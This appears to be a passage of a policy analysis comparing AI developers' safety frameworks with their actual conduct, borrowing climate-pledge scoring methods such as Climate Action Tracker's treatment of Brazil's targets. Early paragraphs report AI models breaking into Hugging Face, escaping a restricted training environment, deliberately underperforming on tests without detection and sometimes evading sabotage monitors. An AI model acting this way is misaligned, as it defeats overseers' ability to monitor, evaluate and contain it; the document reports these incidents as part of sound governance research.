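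OpenAI held back its largest planned training run before it formally rated Astra Critical, so the rating was not the reason for the delay. OpenAI said it slowed down because of early evidence about Astra and an incident in which an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it meant to release, as ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) also reported. It held back its largest planned run for longer, restarting it on 28 August. It formally rated Astra Critical on 1 September and released the model two days later.

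The threshold therefore clearly explains the restrictions on Astra, but OpenAI might well have paused the other training even without a framework. It paused again in late September, after a research model got out of a restricted training environment. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch*, that pause covered training, evaluations and any use of its most capable models with tools. At OpenAI in 2026, incidents seem to have changed practice at least as much as thresholds did.

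OpenAI's safeguards for dangerous models also changed while its framework stayed the same. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity, and it says it has strengthened its protections with each launch since. In tests that tried to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model rated High. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to more of its work with Astra, but the model became harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its visible reasoning. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks.

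Anthropic also kept its new promise to publish Risk Reports, which it introduced in version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026. In May, METR (2026) published an outside review of part of the first report. In that part, Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, and it gave METR non-public material to check the argument. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and issued an updated review that took the planned changes into account.

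Version 3.0 required outside review only for heavily redacted reports on "highly capable" models, so it probably didn't require this one, and Anthropic did slightly more than it had promised. The first report was still poorly argued on an important point, which a count of published reports would not show.

### Looser text that records existing practice

When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it listed four ways it had fallen short. It had finished a round of evaluations three days late, and it had replaced some of the specified tests of autonomy without updating the policy. Some evaluations didn't use basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as letting it try several times. In one domain, the tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy called for.

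Anthropic responded to two of these by relaxing its rules on the interval between evaluations and on the safety margin, which it couldn't estimate confidently with its methods. It concluded that it needed to make its policies more flexible and track its own compliance better.

A coder should still record both changes as weakenings, but neither shows that Anthropic became less careful in October 2024. The tests for the sixfold margin were already inadequate under the stricter rule, and the late evaluations had benefited from the extra days. The record therefore shows that Anthropic fell short of its rules and then loosened them, but it is only weak evidence that its practice got worse.

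How much such a change matters depends on what a framework is for. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one original goal was to create "forcing functions", rules that would push companies to work urgently on reducing risk. If a framework works that way, lowering a requirement to match current practice does harm even if practice stays the same that day, because it removes the pressure to meet the original requirement. OpenAI describes its framework partly as a record, writing in a separate governance document that the Preparedness Framework is meant to reflect its "evolving practices". A record should change whenever practice does, so weaker wording is bad news only if the practice got weaker too.

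### Stricter text that is never applied

A company can easily strengthen a promise that it doesn't expect to have to keep soon. The condition that triggers the promise may never arise, or the company may not assign anyone to the work. The company may also misjudge whether the promise applies, and OpenAI's monitoring shows how. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. It wasn't monitoring the model that broke out. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed this to underestimating what the model could do. OpenAI didn't breach a newly strengthened promise in this case, but the same mistake would keep a company from applying a strict rule for dangerous models to one it wrongly thinks is harmless.

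xAI is the closest case of a company tightening its framework's text without matching it in practice. Its December 2025 revision strengthened three existing commitments and weakened one. In its index seven months later, the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a release decision. It called the company's thresholds "effectively non-binding".

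That criticism is serious but unproven. xAI's framework did make release conditional on a limit for dishonesty, so the claim that nothing in the text connected thresholds to release is too strong. Showing that thresholds didn't affect release in practice would require an example of a model that was released after crossing one, and the index's summary doesn't give any. There is also no evidence that xAI was more careful before the revision, so the case can't show that its practice became looser.

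### Studies that compare conduct with promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies against the eight commitments that the White House secured from AI developers in 2023, using only conduct the companies had disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

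A zero here means a company published nothing to show it had kept the promise. Some of those companies surely protect their weights fairly well but don't describe how, because details could help a thief. The study is therefore better evidence about how far outsiders can verify promises than about how often companies break them.

The more recent study, the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examines whether companies act when outsiders find a problem. It covers 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The researchers extracted 1,120 findings from these reports, of which 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that could be a safety hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks. For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings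 that met their criteria for significant risk, they found no specific and proportionate public response. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

A company counts as having responded only if it documented a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. A company that fixed the problem quietly counts as not having responded. Nobody outside the companies knows how often this happened. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 findings counted as having no response, they would have dealt with 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%, instead of the 14% that the public evidence supports.

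The Belfer Center study also doesn't measure broken promises, because a developer can ignore an outside finding without violating its framework. But its data could help show whether changes in a framework's text are accompanied by changes in the developer's conduct. A researcher could compare how often each developer responded to findings from the year before a revision and from the year after it. The 179 findings are spread over several years and many companies, so there would be few for any one revision, and only a large change would be convincing.

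### Practice that changes through other agreements

Companies also make safety promises outside their frameworks. In September 2026, six of them signed a voluntary accord with the Trump administration on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* covered the meeting, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to do:

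| What each company agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Announce a dated roadmap for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for these controls | January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent board committee review its compliance | January 2027 |

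The accord's five commitments are about process, and their deadlines are unusually clear. By early January, anyone will be able to check whether the six companies have announced roadmaps, and journalists can ask who the auditors are. But as Stan points out, the accord remains voluntary and sets no date by which the auditors must finish. It also doesn't commit the companies to publishing what the auditors find or acting on it.

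The accord could still change practice a good deal. Anthropic and OpenAI weakened their commitments to audits in later versions of their frameworks, so both companies may soon have more outside auditing than their own policies require. A coder comparing the framework texts would record no change. If a company then wrote its audits into its next framework, the coder would record an addition and might credit the revision with a change that the accord had already brought about. Keeping a dated list of outside agreements beside the framework versions helps avoid this mistake. The list would also show that Microsoft and Amazon, which have frameworks, didn't sign the accord.

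### Four measures of practice

In a framework, a developer makes promises about testing, safeguards, who can approve exceptions, and when to hold a model back. A researcher can pair each promise with something observable.

| Measure | What to record | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation timing | The date each test was due, the date it finished and the release date | Sometimes; lateness usually comes to light only if the developer admits it |
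| Safeguards at release | Which required protections were working on release day, and how they performed in tests | Often, but mostly in the developer's own words |
| Exceptions | How often leaders waived a rule, accepted a substitute or overruled their safety advisers | Seldom |
| Delays | The planned date, the actual date and the reason | The delay sometimes is; the planned date seldom |

Evaluation timing has the advantage of being a number. If a developer extends the permitted interval between evaluations from three months to six but keeps testing every three, only the text has loosened. If it starts testing every six months, the practice has loosened too. Anthropic's three-day lapse is known only because the company reported it. This makes developers hard to compare, because one that admits small lapses looks worse than one that never checks for them.

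Safeguards at release are the easiest to track, because developers describe them when they launch a model. A filter can be in force and still work badly, so the description should be paired with a test result. OpenAI's refusal rates for Sol and Astra are useful for this, although they come from its own tests. Companies also change their tests as models improve, so a researcher needs scores for the old and new models on the same test.

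The number of exceptions a developer makes to its framework would be the most revealing measure, but it is the hardest to get. At OpenAI, exceptions would include cases in which leadership rejected the Safety Advisory Group's advice. If leadership had rejected one recommendation in fifty before a revision and ten in fifty after it, practice would have loosened, regardless of what the new text required. Developers could publish this count without revealing technical secrets. Reports from staff are another possible source. In March 2026, Anthropic published a revised policy on reporting noncompliance that gives employees more channels and lets them ask informally about possible violations. If reports rose after that, the cause could be more violations or easier reporting.

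Delays attract the most attention, but they are easy to misread. OpenAI said that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but outsiders can't work out by how much without the original schedule. The release came 27 days after OpenAI's first warning, but the company might have needed most of that time anyway. The reason for a delay also matters. In June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of release, citing national security. Because the government made that decision, it shouldn't be counted as self-restraint under Anthropic's policy. Companies also have more reason to announce a delay that makes them look responsible than to disclose that they considered a delay and decided against it.

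### Commitments that nothing has triggered

Many of the most important promises apply only in conditions that haven't arisen. OpenAI introduced a Critical level in December 2023, and no model met it until Astra. For more than two and a half years, OpenAI had no occasion to keep or break its promises about Critical models, so its record couldn't show whether it would honour them under pressure.

Until a promise is triggered, it reveals little about whether the developer would keep it. Suppose half of all developers are reliable and would keep a difficult promise 90% of the time, while the rest would keep it 10% of the time. If the promise has never been triggered, the chance that a given developer is reliable is still 50%, however many years have passed. After one trigger, the chance rises to 90% if the developer kept the promise and falls to 10% if it didn't.

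This makes revisions to untriggered promises very hard to judge by a developer's conduct. Anthropic replaced its original promise to pause before it had released a model that the promise would clearly have stopped. A study of practice would find no change between the week before and the week after. The loss is in what Anthropic would have done later under the original promise, which now can't be observed. A developer can also avoid triggering a promise by testing less thoroughly or by deciding that an ambiguous result falls below the threshold, so a record of kept promises may result from the discretion that the promises were supposed to limit.

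Developers could leave better evidence by publishing every decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold, including when it has not. OpenAI did a little of this in August when it noted that it had assessed earlier models, including Sol, as High but not Critical. If developers published the test results and an outside reviewer's view with each decision, readers could see how close a model had come to the threshold and whether the standard of proof had changed between models.

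## How successive climate pledges are scored

Climate policy has the most developed method for judging whether a revised promise is stricter than the one before. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country writes its own pledge to limit greenhouse gas emissions and renews it every five years. Article 4.3 says that each new pledge will go further than the country's current one, but the agreement doesn't define "further", and nobody has the power to reject a pledge that falls short. Outside groups judge the pledges instead.

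### The method

The World Resources Institute, a research organisation, sets out the basic comparison in *Determining Impacts of NDC Enhancement on Country-Level Emissions*. An analyst estimates what a country would emit in the target year if it met its old pledge and if it met its new one, then checks whether the second figure is lower and, where possible, by how much. Both estimates need to use the same data and definitions. Climate Action Tracker, a project that rates governments' climate targets, also compares pledges with the emissions it expects under current policies.

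A hypothetical country emitted 100 million tonnes in 2005. Its old pledge was a 30% cut by 2030, which allows 70 million tonnes. Its new pledge is a 40% cut, which allows 60 million, so it is stronger by 10 million tonnes. But if current policies would already bring emissions down to 55 million, the country can keep its new pledge without adopting new policies. Climate Action Tracker's *2035 Climate Target Update Tracker* puts such updates in the category "did not increase ambition", along with those that changed little or nothing.

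### Brazil's unchanged percentage

In its first pledge, Brazil aimed to cut emissions to 37% below their 2005 level by 2025 and 43% below by 2030. It also gave these targets in absolute terms, which Climate Action Tracker (2020) reports as 1.3 and 1.2 billion tonnes. In December 2020 Brazil confirmed both percentages. By then, however, it had a new emissions inventory with a much higher estimate for 2005, and the same percentage of a larger number allows more emissions. The energy research firm Enerdata gives the figures for three versions of the 2030 target:

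| Version | Promised cut | Estimate of 2005 emissions (billion tonnes) | Emissions allowed in 2030 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 43% | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 2020 | 43% | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 2022 | 50% | 2.6 | 1.3 |

To keep the limit at 1.2 billion tonnes in 2020, Brazil would have had to promise a cut of about 57%.

Climate Action Tracker concluded that Brazil's 2020 update broke the Paris Agreement's rule on progression. Someone comparing only the wording could easily have called the update a tightening because, according to the group's *Climate Target Update Tracker*, it turned Brazil's 2030 target from an "indicative" one into a commitment and added an aim of climate neutrality by 2060. But the text also contained warning signs, since Brazil no longer translated its percentages into tonnes and dropped its earlier targets on illegal deforestation and forest restoration.

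Brazil could reply that correcting an inventory is good practice, and that it did so using a better method of estimating emissions from land use. If that method also raises the estimate of Brazil's 2030 emissions, part of the extra 0.4 billion tonnes is only a change in measurement, and a fair comparison would recalculate the old limit with the new method. Climate Action Tracker answers that the estimates of past emissions had changed but the outlook had not. It calculated that, excluding land use, the new target would allow 2030 emissions to be 27% higher than when Brazil ratified the agreement in 2016.

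Climate Action Tracker had meanwhile changed its own method for judging a country's fair share of the effort. Climate Action Tracker's *Brazil* (2021) therefore gives the rating of both targets under both methods:

| 2030 target | Old rating method | New rating method |
|---|---|---|
| As pledged in 2015 | Insufficient | Almost sufficient |
| As pledged in 2020 | Highly insufficient | Critically insufficient |

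The 2020 target is worse than its predecessor under either method. The published rating went from "insufficient" to "critically insufficient", which combines the change in target with the change in method and understates how far the target fell under the new method. No published rating of AI safety frameworks comes with a table like this.

### Brazil's later updates

At the Glasgow climate summit in November 2021, Brazil raised its 2030 target to a 50% cut, which its environment minister called "a new, more ambitious climate goal" (*Brazil pledges higher greenhouse emissions cuts*, 2021). The target was more ambitious than the 2020 pledge, since it lowered the emissions limit from 1.6 to 1.3 billion tonnes, but the new limit was still slightly higher than the one set in 2015. In Climate Action Network's *Brazil's NDC Magic*, campaigners estimated that the new target only returned Brazil to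 its 2015 limit. Their base-year figure was a little lower than Enerdata's, and a difference of 0.1 billion tonnes is enough to change whether the 2021 target counts as weaker than the 2015 one or equal to it.

*Brazil restores stricter climate goals* (Maisonnave, 2023) reports that in September 2023, under a new president, Brazil said it would reinstate its stricter target from 2015. Each comparison of consecutive versions after 2020 therefore shows a tightening, but together these changes only reversed one loosening.

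This wasn't Brazil's first such episode. In January 2010, Brazil promised to cut its 2020 emissions by 36.1% to 38.9% from a forecast of what they would otherwise be. When it put the target into national law that December, it kept the percentages but raised the forecast from 2.7 to 3.2 billion tonnes, which allowed emissions to be about a fifth higher. The law was firmer in one respect, because the target no longer depended on foreign money. Under Zhu's codebook, this would count as a mixed change and be recorded as a weakening.

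Other countries could still do the same. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2025) notes that Kenya measures its target against a forecast and reserves the right to revise that forecast. Nigeria used to measure its target this way, and revising its forecast changed how ambitious the target was, but it now measures cuts from its actual 2018 emissions.

### Comparing pledges for different years

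The latest round of pledges runs to 2035, while the previous round ran to 2030, which makes it harder to define when a new pledge is stronger than the last. Suppose a country emits 100 units in 2025, has pledged to reach 80 by 2030, and now pledges to reach 70 by 2035. The new target is lower, but the promised cuts slow from 4 units a year to 2. If a safe path would require 70 units in 2030 and 50 in 2035, the gap between the country's target and that path also grows, from 10 units to 20.

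The global results were similar. WRI's *STATEMENT* on the UN's 2025 analysis put the 2035 targets about 6% below the previous targets for 2030, though the count left out countries with nearly two-thirds of emissions. The International Energy Agency's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* found that the yearly pace of cuts was not significantly faster than in the previous round. *The new NDCs for 2035*, from the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, found a wider gap to the Paris Agreement's temperature goals in 2035 than in 2030.

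Climate Action Tracker has come to judge progression partly by whether a pledge narrows that gap. Calling a slower cut a reversal would be too strict, but this kind of test is defensible because the climate responds to total emissions, whether or not governments improve on their earlier pledges. However, the test blurs the distinction between how ambitious a pledge is and how much it has changed. A country can improve on its last pledge and still fail because the world has five fewer years left to cut emissions.

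The round closed in late 2026 with a poor overall result. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.6°C of warming by 2100 if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets, the same as a year earlier. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) gives the latest figures from the UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) annual Emissions Gap Report. Fully delivering the pledges would cut emissions by 11% to 15% between 2025 and 2035, but the lowest path still available for returning to 1.5°C requires a 45% cut.

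Even these headline numbers change for reasons unrelated to the pledges. UNEP now puts the 2035 gap at 16 billion tonnes, assuming that countries also deliver their conditional pledges. Measured against the 1.5°C scenario in its 2025 report, the gap would have been 25 billion, according to the summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). UNEP changed the benchmark because the old path had become impossible, so the smaller gap is not a sign of progress. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) showed projected warming under the pledges falling by about 0.3°C in a year, but UNEP attributed 0.1°C of that drop to new methods and expected the US withdrawal from the agreement to cancel another 0.1°C.

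### Pledges with conditions

Many developing countries make an unconditional pledge and a larger one that depends on foreign finance or other help. Trackers mostly report both. PBL estimates that the new pledges would cut global emissions by 8% to 9% from their 2019 level without the conditional parts, and by 11% to 12% with them. The UN also reports both totals. Where a country has only a conditional target, the UNFCCC, the UN's climate secretariat, fills the gap in the unconditional total by carrying forward emissions from the country's previous target.

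Climate Action Tracker compares a developing country's conditional target with the cuts that would be cheapest for the world as a whole, which the country might need help to make. It rates an unconditional target on a separate scale, based on what the country should do with its own resources. Brazil had no separate conditional target in 2020, so Climate Action Tracker rated its one target on both scales. Brazil had also asked for $10 billion a year in climate finance without making clear whether its targets depended on the money, which no scoring rule can resolve.

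### Pledges that current policy would meet anyway

Russia has promised to bring its emissions, excluding land use, to 27% to 33% below their 1990 level by 2035. Climate Action Tracker expects Russia's current policies to bring them to 30% to 35% below. When it projects global warming from governments' targets, it replaces any target weaker than current policies with the emissions level it expects under those policies, so the weaker target doesn't affect the projection.

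For the same reason, a good record of compliance is less impressive than it sounds. Commenting on UNEP's latest report, the climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026) pointed out that countries on track to meet their pledges typically set targets much weaker than what current trends would achieve. An AI developer that has never broken its framework may likewise have promised only what it was already doing.

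But a promise that adds nothing today can matter later if policies weaken. Climate Action Tracker expected US emissions to be 29% to 39% below their 2005 level by 2030 under the Biden administration's policies, and now expects 19% to 30% under Trump's. A pledge to cut them by 25% would have looked redundant under the first forecast but not under the second. It wouldn't have helped in practice, since the United States has left the agreement and abandoned its targets. Still, redundant promises should be labelled separately rather than ignored, so that readers can see which promises require new effort and which only guard against backsliding.

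Climate Action Tracker's totals for this category also need adjusting before they can be compared over time. By the end of 2021, it had found 23 stronger updates and 12 that did not increase ambition. From 2022 until the 2024 summit, it found 5 stronger updates and 37 that did not increase ambition. The later figures add up to more than the 40 governments it analyses, so they must count the EU's 27 members individually, while the earlier figures count the EU once. Counting the EU once in both periods changes the later figures to 5 stronger updates and 11 others, which is still a clear decline but a much smaller one than in the published totals.

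### Pledges that resist comparison

Some pledges can't be converted into tonnes of emissions. According to Climate Watch's *Explore NDCs Methodology* (2023), a country can promise actions, such as passing a law, or outcomes other than emissions. Trackers also lack the staff to study every country. Climate Action Tracker lists 133 countries with a 2035 pledge but provides no analysis for 78 of them. Listing these countries is better than leaving them out because it shows readers how much of the world the verdicts cover.

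Climate Policy Initiative's *NDCs 3.0 Scorecards* offer a method for scoring promises without a number that is much closer to what is needed for safety frameworks. They grade the old and new pledges on one indicator at a time, mark the change as up, down or level, and quote the relevant text alongside so that readers can check the rating. Botswana moved from "moderate" to "strong" for the scope of its financial needs, because its 2022 pledge estimated the cost of emissions cuts only and its 2024 pledge also covered adaptation to climate change. The change is marked as up even though the estimated cost of the emissions cuts fell from $18.4 billion to $3.7 billion, because the indicator measures what the country costed, not how much it plans to spend.

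### Restating old promises for safety frameworks

Anthropic's footnote in version 2.2 closely parallels the Brazilian case, because the promise to apply the ASL-3 standard stayed the same while the standard narrowed. Climate Action Tracker's *Guide to a good 2035 climate target* (2024) recommends absolute targets so that governments can't weaken them through accounting. A developer could similarly write its promise to name the attackers it will defend against, instead of relying on a label that it defines elsewhere.

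An assessor can't put a framework through a new emissions inventory, but can put a fixed set of cases through both versions. These four use changes described earlier:

| Test case | Earlier version | Later version | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sophisticated insider, not working for a state, tries to steal an ASL-3 model from Anthropic | Covered by the standard (2.1) | Excluded (2.2) | Looser |
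| AI progress runs at 2.5 units a year, against 1 without AI's help and a fastest earlier pace of 1.5 | Fast enough for Anthropic's threshold (3.1) | Too slow (3.4) | Looser |
| An OpenAI model can find and exploit flaws in many well-protected systems, but not in all software | Probably High (beta) | Critical (2) | Tighter |
| Meta trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations that only equals the best existing ones | Outside the stated scope (1.1, March 2025) | Covered (2) | Tighter |

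The cases serve the same purpose as the common data in the climate method. Like a list of central commitments, they should be fixed before the new version comes out. They should include some near each threshold, where revisions matter most.

Conditions need the same treatment, so an assessor could report what each version requires if competitors are careful and what it requires if they aren't. Anthropic's move from version 1.0 to 3.0 looks moderate in the first situation and severe in the second. The climate terms need adjusting, though, because a conditional climate pledge usually adds to a minimum that the country will deliver anyway, whereas the clauses about competitors at OpenAI and Anthropic let the company do less. A framework's unconditional promise is therefore whatever remains after the developer has used every exception.

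### Where the comparison with climate breaks down

Climate pledges can be measured in tonnes of emissions, so a tracker can add Brazil's loss to another country's gain and work out their combined effect on the planet. Safety frameworks have no comparable unit, so the test cases can show which situations a revision made stricter or looser, but those changes can't be added up into a total. Even with tonnes, the score depends on what the tracker decides to count. Brazil's 2035 target looks reasonable with forests included, but when Climate Action Tracker excludes them, the target for the rest of the economy is close to what current policies would achieve.

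Climate pledges also set a target year, such as 2030, when anyone can compare a country's emissions with its limit. A developer's promise about a dangerous model may take effect next month or never. Old and new versions of a safety framework can still be compared by what each would require once a model has a particular capability, but this doesn't tell anyone when to check whether the developer kept its promise.

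The comparison with current policy is the hardest part to copy for AI frameworks. Modellers can forecast a country's emissions using mostly public information about its laws, power stations and economy. Outsiders don't have equivalent information about what an AI company would do without its framework. An assessor could use the company's recent conduct as a rough substitute, but only for promises that already apply, such as those on testing or security.

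AI developers also have no equivalent of the Paris Agreement's Article 4.3, which says each new pledge should go further than the last. Even California's law lets them promise less than before. The climate rule is itself weak, since it didn't stop Brazil from loosening its target in 2020. It gave critics a standard to hold Brazil to, and the government restored its original target within three years, though probably more because of a change of president than because of the rule. Even with the rule, the latest round of pledges has left projected warming where it was.
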